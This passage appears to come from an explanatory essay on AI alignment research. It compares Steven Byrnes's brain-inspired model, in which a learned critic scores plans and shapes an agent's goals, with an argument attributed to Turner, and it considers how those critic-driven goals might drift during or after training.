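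Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, describes a different kind of system in his model of the brain, where one part generates thoughts and plans and a learned critic scores them as they arise. The brain keeps plans that score high and drops those that score low. The critic strongly influences the system's goals, and it can favor a plan that would lead to little actual reward. Byrnes has therefore suggested that developers of such a system could influence its goals by editing how its critic scores particular concepts, such as human flourishing. Seth Herd, who has modeled human decisions as a cycle of proposing plans, predicting their outcomes and accepting or rejecting them, has defended a similar approach.

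Turner's argument and Byrnes's model mostly concern different systems, so they conflict less than they might seem to. Turner's warning fits an actor that chooses actions without using its critic, while Byrnes starts with a critic that already scores plans. In the brain, evolution would have connected the critic to the choice of plans, so Byrnes's model is not evidence that training would turn the first kind of system into the second.

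If training did make that connection, the goal could keep changing throughout training. While the value loss was active, outcomes worse than predicted would lower the critic's scores for the plans that led to them. If developers removed the value output but continued to train the policy, the scores might gradually stop predicting returns. If developers stopped training altogether, the search would keep using the scores it had, including any that were wrong.
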